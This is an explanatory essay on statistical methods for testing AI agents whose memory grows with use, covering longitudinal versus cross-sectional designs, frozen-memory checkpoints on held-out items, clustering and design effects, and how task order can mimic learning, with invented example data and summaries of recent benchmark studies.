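# Repeated-measures designs and growth-curve models for AI agents that accumulate memory

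## Why an agent that remembers has to be tested more than once

A repeated-measures design tests the same subjects on several occasions. A growth-curve model describes statistically how their scores change over those occasions, both on average and from one subject to another. Education researchers use the two together to follow children learning to read, and medical researchers use them to follow patients through a treatment. The same methods suit AI agents that store their past work and draw on it later. Such an agent may be better or worse at its job after a thousand tasks than after ten, and a single test cannot show which.

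### How an agent changes while its model stays the same

An agent is a language model joined to tools and instructions that let it carry out tasks in many steps. The model only produces text. The tools turn some of that text into actions, such as opening a web page or running a program, and return the results to the model, which then chooses the next action. How the model responds to an input depends on its weights, the billions of numbers its developer adjusted during training. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so unless something else carries information from one task to the next, the model starts every task in the same state.

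Memory is that further mechanism. The word covers anything an agent stores from past work and can use later, including notes, workflows, code and saved context. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of the field, define it as an external repository that links the frozen weights to a changing environment. In their account, one step of an agent's work looks like this:

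aₜ ~ π(aₜ | I, oₜ, mₜ; θ), with mₜ = Retrieve(M, oₜ)

At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ, such as an error message. A search of the whole memory M returns the few entries mₜ that look relevant. The model, with weights θ, uses those entries, the observation and its standing instructions I to assign a probability to each possible action. The agent's next action aₜ is a random draw from those probabilities. Over months of use, θ and I can stay fixed while M grows, so two copies of an agent with identical weights may handle the same task differently because one has more in its memory.

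Suppose an agent files an expense claim on a company website and tries three wrong menus before it finds the form. The simplest kind of memory stores the full log of that attempt. A more refined kind, which Luo and colleagues call reflection, stores a critique or correction instead, such as a note that the form is under "Payroll". After dozens of similar claims, the agent might compress the logs into a short general procedure for that website. In each case, later claims can go faster than the first even though nobody has retrained the model.

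Stored material can also do harm. Luo and colleagues point to recent studies in which unlimited memory growth lowered agents' performance because mistakes in the store spread into later work. They also note that outdated knowledge often fails without any visible sign. If the company moves the expense form, the old note still matches the query "where is the expense form?", so the search keeps returning it. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory system, reports this problem in a consumer product, where the "saved memories" that ChatGPT had kept since 2024 tended to become incorrect or irrelevant over time. We therefore can't safely assume that an agent will get better or worse as it accumulates memory. Useful procedures and stale notes can build up in the same store, and the balance between them may shift as it grows.

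Agents that remember are now consumer products. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can book travel, send email and pursue longer projects, in the United States in September 2026. Axios's *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta designed it to be more proactive and long-running than typical chatbots. Meta (2026) advertises that Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once, and its *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes the agent as learning from conversations and "getting sharper along the way". The announcement includes no measurement of how much sharper Muse gets, or over how long. OpenAI similarly promises that its agents, called dots, "learn what matters to you" (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). It opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2, 2026.

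A test of Muse on the day someone installs it covers only an agent with an empty memory, a state that lasts a few hours. If Meta's description is accurate, this is also the weakest Muse that person will ever have. After six months, the same weights work with the habits, saved passwords, preferences and unfinished plans of one particular household, and these differ from one household to the next.

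### The vocabulary of a study over time

A run is one agent's history from empty memory to the end of the experiment. If a researcher starts the same agent six times with empty memory and lets each copy build up its own store, that makes six runs of one agent. Experience is the amount of work behind the agent at a given moment, counted since its memory was empty. A researcher can count it in tasks completed, in hours worked or in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. These clocks need not agree, since one hard task may use more tokens than fifty easy ones, and a growth curve needs one of them on its horizontal axis. (Luo and colleagues use "experience" for something narrower, the general rules that an agent distils from many past attempts.)

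In a study of memory, a checkpoint is a point in a run at which the researcher tests the agent's ability. Machine-learning engineers normally use the word for a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training, but here the weights stay the same throughout the run.

The test consists of held-out items, which are tasks that never enter the agent's memory. Otherwise, an agent that stored the solution to an item at the first checkpoint will pass that item at the second, and its score will rise even if it has become no better at anything else. Because an agent may store test items as it works on them, researchers usually test it with a frozen copy of its memory and discard the copy afterwards.

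A run's trajectory is the sequence of its scores across checkpoints. Papers on agents usually use the word differently, to mean the log of what an agent observed and did within a single task. The tested horizon is the largest amount of experience at which researchers tested any run in a study. If the longest run stopped at 320 tasks and the researcher tested it there, the tested horizon is 320 tasks, even if customers use the product for longer.

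### Different agents at different ages, or the same runs followed

Researchers can collect scores at different amounts of experience in two ways. In a cross-sectional study, they test different agents of different ages, usually at about the same time. In a longitudinal study, they test the same runs repeatedly as the agents gain experience. Cross-sectional data are much quicker to gather. A company with a million customers could sample week-old and year-old agents and plot a curve the same day.

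A small invented example shows what can go wrong. Three customers own the same agent. On the day of the test A's agent has completed 10 tasks, B's 40 and C's 160, and they score 20, 30 and 40 percent. It looks as though every fourfold increase in experience adds ten points. Now suppose that someone had also tested the two older agents earlier in their lives:

| Agent | Score after 10 tasks | Score after 40 tasks | Score after 160 tasks |
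|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | | |
| B | 30 | 30 | |
| C | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Neither of the older agents has improved. C's owner connected more tools and wrote better instructions on the first day, and C's agent scored 40 from the start. The cross-sectional study uses only the last entry in each row, and its slope comes entirely from differences between owners.

The algebra is short. Write the score of agent i after x tasks as yᵢ(x) = sᵢ + g(x), where sᵢ is that agent's level at 10 tasks and g(x) is the growth since then, for the moment the same for every agent. Comparing a younger agent i, at x₁ tasks, with an older agent j, at x₂ tasks, gives

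yⱼ(x₂) − yᵢ(x₁) = (sⱼ − sᵢ) + [g(x₂) − g(x₁)]

The second bracket is the growth the researcher wants to measure. The first is a difference between two agents that has nothing to do with growth, and a cross-sectional comparison cannot separate the two brackets. When the researcher follows one agent, i and j are the same, so the first bracket is zero.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose A's agent starts at 40, B's at 30 and C's at 20, and each gains ten points with every fourfold increase in experience. On the day of the test, A's agent scores 40, B's has risen from 30 to 40, and C's has risen from 20 to 40. The cross-sectional curve is flat, although C's agent has doubled its score. This pattern is plausible for commercial agents because companies keep improving their products, so the customers who joined last may well have started with the best version.

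For the same reason, a company's chart of improvement "over time" may not show how an agent changes as it accumulates memory. In *Dreaming*, OpenAI evaluates how ChatGPT's memory has improved over time by comparing the memory systems of 2024, 2025 and 2026. This comparison can show whether the newest design is better, but it doesn't track what happens to one user's stored memory as it fills up over three years, even though OpenAI built the new system with "multi-year time horizons" in mind and made staying current one of its three criteria. Similarly, if a company replaces the model inside an agent that is already in use, the weights change, so nobody can credit a jump in the score to memory alone.

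A researcher who controls the experiment can correct a cross-sectional study by randomly assigning agents to ages. Differences in starting level then cancel on average, though they still add noise. Suppose starting levels vary between agents with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the researcher tests six agents at one age and six others at another. Those differences alone give the estimated growth a standard error of 8 × √(2/6), or about 4.6 points. Testing the same six agents at both ages removes this source of error if they all grow by the same amount. Real runs also differ in how fast they grow, and mixed-effects models are designed largely to handle this variation. These regressions estimate both the average course and each run's departure from it.

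Longitudinal studies take time. Following a run through a year of work means having the agent do all of that work, although it can often finish the tasks faster than a customer would supply them. Most studies will therefore cover much less work than an agent would do over the life of the product.

### Claims that an agent cannot do something

This shortfall matters most when safety depends on the result. Developers may justify deployment with an inability claim, which states that a system cannot do some dangerous thing. A developer might argue that its agent is safe to release without special safeguards because it cannot break into a well-defended computer network unaided. To support this, the developer typically tests the agent on tasks that such a break-in would require and shows that it scores below a level fixed in advance. If a system never changes in use, a careful test before release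 can support the claim for as long as the system is on sale. If an agent accumulates memory, the claim must still hold after months of work, but the score only measures the agent's ability on the day of the test. Testing at several checkpoints narrows this gap, but only up to the longest period tested. Beyond that, the developer has to rely on a fitted curve, which is reliable only under conditions that need a separate argument.

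### Six invented runs

The following data are invented. A researcher starts six independent runs of one agent, each with empty memory. Each run takes a test of 100 held-out items after 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 tasks. The scores are averages over the six runs.

| Tasks completed | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score (percent) | 20 | 26 | 31 | 34 | 36 | 37 |
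| Gain since the last checkpoint (points) | | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Memory helped this agent, whose mean score nearly doubled over the study. But its gains shrank at every step, and the gain per task shrank faster than the bottom row shows, because each step took twice as many tasks as the last. The agent gained 0.6 points per task between 10 and 20 tasks, but only about 0.006 per task between 160 and 320.

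The last two columns are not enough to tell whether growth has stopped. The final gain of one point is a rise from 216 to 222 correct answers out of 600, and those six answers could equally be luck or part of a slow rise that will continue for a long time. The average also hides differences between runs, since five may have levelled off while the sixth is still climbing.

An owner who gives the agent twenty tasks a day reaches the tested horizon of 320 tasks in sixteen days and 10,000 in about sixteen months, so the score at 10,000 matters to a fairly ordinary customer. That is almost exactly five more doublings beyond the end of the table. If growth has stopped, the score stays at 37 percent. If each gain is half the one before, it rises to just under 38. If every doubling keeps adding one point, as the last one did, it reaches about 42. If old notes become outdated faster than the agent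 replaces them, the score falls below 37, and the six averages don't rule that out.

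## What is measured at each checkpoint

A score such as the 37 percent at the end of that invented study depends on decisions the researcher has to make before the first run, such as how many attempts and steps the agent gets at each item and whether a slow correct answer counts as much as a fast one. In *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), agents answer questions about an unfamiliar database, and a correct answer earns 1 − q/15, where q is the number of exploratory queries the agent used. An agent that needs 12 queries every time scores 0.2 per correct answer. If its notes later let it use only 3, it scores 0.8, even though it answers the same questions correctly. This is a sensible way to measure usefulness, but an inability claim needs the plain success rate under a generous budget, since even a slow success refutes it.

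### Four curves from one run

Even after the researcher has chosen an outcome, a single run yields four different curves, and a paper may report any of them as performance over time. The current-task score A(k) is the agent's score on the k-th task it receives. The cumulative average Ā(k) is the mean of A(1) to A(k). The held-out score H(k) is the share of a fixed set of held-out items that the agent solves with the memory it has after k tasks. The best score so far is the largest of A(1) to A(k).

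Here is an invented agent that completes 80 tasks in blocks of ten. All scores are percentages.

| Tasks completed | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current block | 40 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Cumulative average | 40 | 50 | 60 | 65 | 68 | 70 | 69 | 65 |
| Best block so far | 40 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Held-out items | 35 | 45 | 55 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 45 | 35 |

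By the end the agent is no better than it was at the start, yet its cumulative average is 65, the same as after 40 tasks, when it was at its peak. The reason is in how the average updates:

Ā(k) − Ā(k−1) = [A(k) − Ā(k−1)] / k

In the seventh block the agent's score dropped by 20 points, to 10 points below the running average. This lowered the average by 10/7, or about 1.4 points. The same shortfall in a later block would lower it less. The best score so far cannot fall, so it would stay at 80 even if the agent failed every task from then on. This measure suits work where the user keeps the best product, such as a program that an agent revises overnight, but it doesn't show what the agent can do now.

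The first row shows the fall but not its cause, since the last twenty tasks may have been harder. The held-out items are the same at each checkpoint, so a fall in scores on them points to the memory (or to luck). For this reason, *ManimAgent* (2026), which evaluates an agent that makes teaching visuals, treats scores on fixed items as its primary evidence.

Much published work still scores agents on the task they are currently doing. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives an agent 120 professional tasks of five levels each, and the agent must pass one level to unlock the next. The best system, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with Opus 5, cleared 47.7 percent of levels when it could revise a failed submission after feedback. Across 17 systems, feedback and revision added a median of 5.3 points. That gain combines what an agent learned from the feedback with the benefit of a second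 try. The completion rate also cannot serve as a growth curve, because every level is a new assignment.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, tried to separate these measures with SeqMem-Eval, a framework that scores the same run in several ways. They tested eight memory methods with two models, Qwen3-8B and MiniMax-M2.7, on streams of coding, mathematics, engineering, physics and tool-use problems and in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. One of their measures is the peak-to-end drop, the highest value of the cumulative average minus its final value. Because it uses the cumulative average, it has the weakness described above. For the invented agent, the peak-to-end drop is 5 points, although the held-out score fell by 25.

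The drop can also be large for reasons unrelated to memory. The biggest that Dong and colleagues report is 48.6 points, for Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld with Agent Workflow Memory, a method that stores procedures from successful tasks. The final average was 51.4 percent, so the peak was 100 percent. Under the formula as written, solving the first task is enough to produce that peak. None of the minima they report falls in the first tenth of a stream, so they may have skipped the opening tasks. If they did, the agent must have solved all of the first fourteen tasks but only about half of the full 140, which suggests that the first fourteen were easy. They don't list the memory-free model's drop on the same stream, which would help show whether memory was responsible.

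### Testing without teaching

Without a frozen copy, the tests can supply most of an agent's experience. In the six invented runs, the first checkpoint came after 10 tasks and had 100 items. An agent that stored what it learned from those items would finish the test with eleven times the experience it had at the start. Psychologists call the resulting improvement a practice effect. Telling the agent which items it passed makes the effect worse, because many memory methods use that feedback to write their lessons. *AdMem* (2026) describes tests in which an agent repeats all the tasks in each new round without a memory reset, and reports that long-term memory helps when similar tasks come back. This is evidence about repeated tasks and doesn't show how the agent would do on work it had never seen.

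A frozen copy prevents practice effects. Making and using one takes four steps:

1. Pause the run and copy the agent's memory, along with any files, databases or accounts that its tools can change.
2. Test the copy on the held-out items. Leave retrieval on, so that the agent can use what it has stored, but block any lasting change to the store.
3. Start every item from the same frozen copy, so that item 40 can't benefit from item 39, and withhold the results from the agent.
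4. Save the scores where the agent cannot read them, discard the copy, and resume the original run from the point where it paused.

Several recent studies follow most of this procedure. *EvoDisco* (2026) keeps retrieval active during held-out tests but stops the agent from writing to memory or reorganising it. In *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, three runs with different random seeds read the same frozen store, and no run can affect another. EdgeBench, a benchmark of 12-hour runs, relies on hidden snapshots.

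*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) shows how much the choice of items matters. The agents learned only from failed attempts. After each update, the researchers had the agent retry the task it had just failed, and at successive checkpoints they froze its memory and tested it on a fixed held-out set. On a simulated discussion forum, one agent recovered 11.1 percent of its earlier failures while its held-out score fell from 55.6 to 48.1 percent. The held-out set had only 27 tasks, so the decline amounts to two tasks and could easily be chance. But the held-out score showed no sign of the improvement one would expect from the retries alone, and the researchers found the same gap between retry and held-out results across three kinds of memory and four environments.

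Testing a frozen copy that cannot write any notes will understate what an agent can do when it works for days on a single hard problem, because it would normally take notes as it goes. When the dangerous task is a long one, the researcher should allow note-taking within each item and delete the notes before the next.

### The same items or fresh ones

The researcher can use the same items at every checkpoint because testing a frozen copy leaves no trace in the run. Reusing the items keeps differences in difficulty between item sets from affecting the comparison between checkpoints. Suppose success rates vary from item to item with a standard deviation of 30 points. Two sets of 100 items drawn at random from the same bank will then differ in average difficulty with a standard error of 30 × √(2/100), or about 4.2 points, which is more than any of the last three gains in the invented study.

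Reusing items also causes problems. Developers who watch the same 100 items for months will tend to tune the agent to them, and items can leak into the agent's ordinary work through channels that nobody thought to copy. Rotating parallel sets protects against both problems, but researchers must account for differences in difficulty. They can calibrate the sets on the agent with empty memory, or give them to different runs in different orders, so that each set appears equally often at each checkpoint and the differences cancel in the average. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) uses one bank of tasks for all the checkpoints and a separate bank for the final memory. This seems the best default, because the repeated bank shows the shape of the curve and the separate bank provides a check on its last point.

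### When gains on current work don't carry over

SeqMem-Eval includes a held-out curve, and the contrast with the online scores is its most useful result. The method with the best online scores was a version of ExpeL, which writes general rules from an agent's successes and failures. Here are its results with Qwen3-8B, in percent:

| Task stream | Online, no memory | Online, ExpeL | Held-out, no memory | Held-out, ExpeL | Held-out items |
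|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 68.6 | 80.2 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 280 |
| Coding | 81.8 | 90.9 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 32 |
| Tool use | 64.5 | 82.0 | 67.8 | 73.3 | 120 |
| Engineering | 50.3 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 54.2 | 96 |
| Physics | 65.6 | 79.7 | 69.0 | 72.1 | 129 |
| Household | 52.9 | 79.3 | 75.0 | 62.5 | 24 |

Online gains range from 9 to 26 points. Held-out gains are mostly small, and in the household simulation the agent did worse with its memory than without it. That difference is only three tasks out of 24, so it deserves little weight. The mathematics result is stronger evidence because it is based on 280 items. Much of the gap between online and held-out gains comes from retries, since this version of ExpeL can attempt each online task up to three times. A version limited to one attempt gained 4.8 points on the mathematics stream, compared with 11.6.

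Dong and colleagues summarise each held-out curve by the slope of a least-squares line. For ExpeL in the household simulation, the slope is +0.220, a rise of 22 points over the whole stream, even though the curve finished below the memory-free score. They report no standard error, and the usual formula would give an unreliable one because it assumes that the checkpoints are independent observations. Successive checkpoints of one run share most of their memory, so a bad rule stored at task 50 can lower every later score and make a single accident look like a trend supported by several checkpoints.

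Two further measures return to tasks the agent has already done. Backward transfer over a horizon of t tasks is the average of

(score on task k with the memory after k + t tasks) − (score on task k with the memory after k tasks)

A positive value means that later experience helped with earlier tasks. One task after the original attempt, the gain was often below 5 points and sometimes negative. This is surprisingly small, given that the agent had just stored that task and its feedback in memory. Over longer intervals, the values fluctuated or shrank.

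Forgetting is calculated from the best attempt at task k instead of the first. It is the highest score at any test within the horizon, minus the score at the end of the horizon. Dong and colleagues found that forgetting generally grows with the horizon, but some growth would appear even if the memory lost nothing. If an agent solves a task half the time whatever its memory holds, it will succeed and then fail in a quarter of cases when tested twice, so measured forgetting averages 25 points. With five tests it averages 47, because the agent has more chances to succeed before failing the last test. Qwen3-8B ran at a setting that makes its answers vary between attempts, so this bias must account for part of the reported rise. Backward transfer avoids the bias because gains and losses can cancel.

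The case study in the same paper gives more convincing evidence of real loss. ExpeL could hold only 20 rules, and the engineering stream moved from heat and steam to electrical subjects. The researchers tested the agent at nine checkpoints on one held-out question about steam condensing in a pipe. The agent answered correctly at four of the first five checkpoints, while its memory still held rules about heat, and at none of the last four, when those rules were gone. This is only one question, and the one early error came when the memory held six rules about heat, the most at any checkpoint. But the score on all 96 engineering items also rose early, then fell back towards the level without memory.

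### The same task with and without memory

Held-out tests are expensive, because every checkpoint needs a full set of extra attempts. Continual Learning Bench takes a cheaper route, which is to score the agent on its current work and subtract a memory-free control. It covers six domains: software repair, radio-spectrum monitoring, disease studies, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. A run consists of between 12 and 120 problems, called instances, with some hidden regularity in common, such as an opponent's habits or a database's odd naming scheme. Nearly every system completed five runs per domain, often with the instances in a different order. For instance t,

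gain = (score with accumulated memory) − (score of the same system on the same instance with no memory)

Subtracting the memory-free score from the score with memory removes the effect of the instance's difficulty. If the memory-free score is dₜ, which is high for an easy instance and low for a hard one, and the score with memory is dₜ + mₜ, then the difference is mₜ. A run of hard instances late in the stream therefore no longer looks like a decline.

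Since the six domains use different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the mean gain by the room the system had for improvement:

normalised gain = (mean with memory − mean without) / (maximum possible mean − mean without)

On the 40 database questions, for example, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 earned a total of 22.05 with memory and 8.20 without, or means of 0.551 and 0.205. The maximum mean is 1, so its normalised gain is the improvement of 0.346 divided by the possible improvement of 0.795, or 43.6 percent. The best average gain over all six domains was 25.4 percent, with a 95 percent interval of ±3.6. Sonnet 4.6 achieved it with the full history of its work in its context and no special memory system. Sonnet 4.6 dates from February 2026, so this result is weak evidence of how much today's models could gain.

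Even after subtraction, the term mₜ depends on both how much the agent has stored and how much instance t rewards stored knowledge. If the later poker opponents are easier to exploit, the gain will rise without any improvement in the memory, and where the control already scores near the maximum, memory can add little to the score. The control score is also noisy. Asawa and colleagues ran the control only once per system and domain because order cannot affect an agent without memory, but the model's answers still vary from one attempt to the next. In the results for each domain, the standard error of the gain equals that of the score with memory, so it leaves out the variation in the control. If a single control run varies as much as a single run with memory, the true standard error is √(1/5 + 1) / √(1/5), or about 2.4, times the published one.

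The control also does not fully isolate the effect of memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that an agent with a history may also have a longer context, more computation per task and tools left in a useful state. It recommends giving both conditions equal budgets and adding another baseline that receives the raw history as plain text.

The control must also be free of memory, which takes care because commercial agent software often loads notes and project instructions automatically. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark design with no results yet, gives five rules. Each run gets a new workspace, never resumes an earlier session, and shares no history, cache or memory store with another run. General memory is off, or at least empty, and nothing a run produces goes into a later run's context. If a second trial has access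 to what the agent learned in the first, the two are not independent repetitions.

A large gain doesn't imply a high level of ability. In the disease studies, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of any system, +0.80, and the lowest score, −0.78. The gain was large because it scored even lower without the notepad. At poker, the same notepad lowered its total over 120 hands by about 200 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes), from 317 without memory. Developers who make an inability claim need the level of ability, and should report the gain beside it.

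### Counting experience

Completed tasks are the most natural unit for the horizontal axis from a customer's point of view and the easiest to count, but they can hide large differences between methods. In SeqMem-Eval, Dong and colleagues found that the memory methods used between about 4 and 36 times as many tokens as the memory-free model on the same tasks. Two methods that look equal after 500 tasks may therefore have used very different numbers of tokens. Tokens track cost and the amount of text processed. An agent that gets quicker as it learns uses fewer tokens per task, so a curve that bends on one axis may look straighter on the other.

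Hours are harder to reproduce because they depend on server speed. The method that used 36 times as many tokens took only 3.2 times as long. But only calendar time includes idle periods. An agent that sits idle for three months completes no tasks and uses no tokens, while the websites and prices in its notes keep changing. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* therefore treats delay and intervening experience as separate quantities and recommends reporting both.

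Memory size is easy to record, but it tracks how long an agent has been accumulating memory only while the store keeps growing. *ManimAgent* tests the effect of the amount stored, giving its agent 0, 50, 100 and 200 records out of about 210 collected over 39 tasks. ExpeL's rule store could never exceed 20 entries, although its contents changed so much that it lost a whole subject. A count of writes would have kept rising. That count may also be a better measure for studying harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, describes a memory that a language model repeatedly condensed, whose usefulness rose and then fell below the no-memory level as the rewrites accumulated.

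A study can log all of these clocks with almost no extra work and name one in advance as the horizontal axis of its main curve. That choice should depend on the claim the study is meant to support. For example, a developer who claims that an agent stays safe through a year of use has to state how many tasks that year contains and how long the agent's notes will have had to become outdated.

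## Separate runs, repeated tests and the order of tasks

The agent took a 100-item test at six checkpoints in each of the six invented runs, which makes 3,600 graded answers. If those answers were independent, the standard error of the agent's average score would be about 0.8 points. The true standard error could easily be three or four times as large, because the answers come in groups.

Each answer belongs to one checkpoint and each checkpoint to one run, which statisticians call nesting. A bad rule stored on the first day of run 4 can lower the scores of hundreds of answers in that run and none in run 5. The items are crossed with the runs, meaning every run includes the same 100 items. If one item has a faulty answer key, all six runs lose that point at all six checkpoints.

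### What 3,600 answers are worth

Let σ² be the variance of a single answer, m the number of answers per run, and ρ the correlation between two answers from the same run. The variance of one run's average is then

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The last bracket is the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. With 600 answers per run and a correlation of 0.02, it is 1 + 599 × 0.02 = 12.98. Dividing the 3,600 answers by 12.98 gives an effective sample size of about 277 for estimating the agent's overall level, and the standard error rises from 0.8 to 2.8 points.

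At an average score of 31 percent, even a correlation of 0.02 means that the runs' true levels vary with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. Longer tests barely help, because only the second term in the first bracket shrinks as m grows. Doubling the number of items would raise the effective number from 277 to 288, while doubling the number of runs would raise it to 555.

This calculation treats the 100 items as the only ones that matter. A claim about other tasks of the same kind has a further source of error, because another 100 items might be easier or harder. If success rates vary between items with a standard deviation of 30 points, this adds a standard error of 30/√100, or 3 points, which more runs will not reduce.

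The same design effect applies when the groups are questions. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave agents without accumulated memory 64 attempts at each question in GAIA, a benchmark of research and reasoning tasks. On its 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o with web search had a correlation of 0.304 between attempts at the same question. The design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.304, or about 20, so the 1,664 answers provide about as much information as 83 independent answers for predicting accuracy on new questions. The paper gives one formula for the standard error that ignores this grouping and a later one that allows for it. On these questions, the first formula gives 0.6 percentage points, and allowing for the grouping gives 2.7.

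### Why the formula fails for growth

The same 12.98 does not apply to a growth rate. Comparing a run with its own earlier scores cancels its starting level, so the constant differences between runs that make the average level so uncertain do not affect the estimated gain.

The invented agent gained 17 points between 10 and 320 tasks. Treating all the answers as independent gives that gain a standard error of 2.6 points, and multiplying by √12.98 would raise it to 9.2. The 2.6 is about right if every run grows by the same amount, but the correct figure is about 4.1 if the true gains vary between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points. The correlation ρ describes how much runs differ in level, so it can't distinguish these cases. Mixed-effects models estimate the variation in growth separately, using random slopes.

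### The Salesforce re-evaluation

Papers on web agents with memory usually report a single run. Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce checked this practice in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, published in August 2026. They tested two memory methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. ReasoningBank writes short lessons from both successes and failures and retrieves the most relevant ones for each new task. They used three benchmarks of browser tasks: WebArena (812 tasks), VisualWebArena (910 tasks that also involve images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). On each benchmark, they ran the same agent three times with each method and three times without memory, using GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025.

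The benchmarks cover 12 subject areas, so the two methods give 24 comparisons. The standard deviation across runs was higher with memory in 17 of them, and more than 50% higher in 11. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

Ye and colleagues found a plausible mechanism in the map tasks. When the map website failed to load, as it sometimes did, the agent used the haversine formula instead, which gives the straight-line distance between two points on a sphere. This occasionally led to a correct answer, and the agent stored the method as a lesson. The earlier the lesson entered a run's memory, the more often the agent retrieved it later. That timing depended on chance, so runs that began identically could diverge.

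The count of 17 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods share the same three control runs in each area. On SCUBA's administrator tasks, the control runs' totals differed by only one task out of 158, and the spread rose by 600 percent with one method and 429 percent with the other. Such close totals are unusual, since about a quarter of the tasks passed in some control runs and failed in others, which alone should give run averages a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The spreads with memory were 2.1 and 1.6 points, roughly what chance would produce. Results from other models were also weaker, with the spread rising in 7 of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

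Scores also vary between runs for agents without memory. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts at software-repair tasks and found that the score from a single run could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. So even if memory adds no variance, one run is weak evidence of growth of a few points.

The Salesforce data also allow a rough estimate of ρ. The published standard deviations use a divisor of three, the number of runs, but estimating the variation among future runs calls for a divisor of two. After that correction, ReasoningBank's runs on the GitLab tasks have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. If all of that came from lasting differences between runs, ρ would be about 0.007, and the 3,600 invented answers would carry as much information as about 690 independent ones. But with only three runs, the 95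 percent interval for the standard deviation is about 2 to 26 points, so these data can't rule out a ρ of 0.02 or much higher.

On WebArena as a whole, ReasoningBank raised the average success rate from 54.8 to 56.3 percent. Ye and colleagues tested this 1.5-point gain by comparing the averages of three runs with memory and three without, which was correct, rather than treating thousands of tasks as independent. They found p = 0.23, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear almost a quarter of the time if memory had no effect. With three more runs of each kind, the gain was 1.4 points and p fell to 0.07. Agent Workflow Memory scored 0.7 points below the control.

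### When the order of tasks looks like experience

Ye and colleagues then gave the agents the same tasks in two shuffled orders, again with three runs each. The table shows average success rates in percent.

| Benchmark and method | No memory | Default order | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8 | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8 | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
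| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |

Shuffling the tasks on WebArena turned ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points into an average loss of 4.5. On VisualWebArena, it did slightly better with shuffled tasks, so a random order isn't always harmful. Clearer instructions and feedback for the memory-writing step recovered 2.9 points on WebArena's first shuffle and 1.1 on the second, but both scores stayed below the memory-free level.

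Every order contains the same tasks, so harder tasks cannot explain the loss. It more likely comes from what the agent stored and when. However, Ye and colleagues report scores for a memory-free agent only in the default order. If one task can change a website in a way that makes a later task harder, shuffling might lower that agent's score too.

The default order can also make learning curves misleading. Ye and colleagues tracked the memory-free agent's average over a moving window of 30 tasks. In two of the three task sets they plot, the average started near 75 percent and fell below 40 percent after task 150. Because this agent had no memory, the decline came from the tasks getting harder. An agent with a useless memory would show the same decline, and it would look like damage from accumulated notes. If the tasks were run in reverse order, the same agent would seem to double its ability.

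When every run uses the same task order, a task's position determines both its difficulty and how much experience the agent brings to it. More runs in that order would estimate the combined effect more precisely but would not separate the two. Testing on held-out items removes the difficulty problem, but the order still affects what the agent learns. An agent that meets easy tasks first may fill its memory with sound procedures before it attempts hard ones. Its growth curve on held-out items then shows how it improves under an easy-first order, which few customers will supply.

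The effect of task order seems to vary widely. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, gave agents the same five trading exercises in three orders, and a different memory method scored highest in each. In the original order, one method, SkillOpt, finished 5.6 points above an agent that stored nothing, but in the reverse order it finished 3.9 points below that agent. Chance during testing probably doesn't explain a swing that large, because the same comparison had a standard deviation of at most 0.9 points across 50 repeated tests of a frozen copy of another method. Chance during learning might explain it, because each method had only ten opportunities to update its memory in each order.

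*EASE* (2026), which describes a system for curating an agent's skills, reports much smaller differences. Six runs started with empty memory and attempted the same 120 household tasks, each in a different order. They scored between 54.2 and 57.5 percent, a range of four tasks. Each order was run only once, so that range includes both the effect of order and chance, and probably neither was large for this system.

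### Designs that separate the causes

The basic design uses independent runs that each start with empty memory. If every run receives its tasks in the same order, the results cover only one order. The simplest remedy is to draw a new random order for each run. The variation between runs then includes the variation due to order, which is appropriate if customers will bring their tasks in no particular sequence. If real work has a typical sequence, orders sampled from work logs are better than random ones.

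With few runs, random orders may happen to put the hard tasks late in most of them. Counterbalancing prevents this. Suppose a researcher divides 320 tasks into four blocks, A to D, and assigns them as follows:

| Run | Tasks 1–80 | Tasks 81–160 | Tasks 161–240 | Tasks 241–320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

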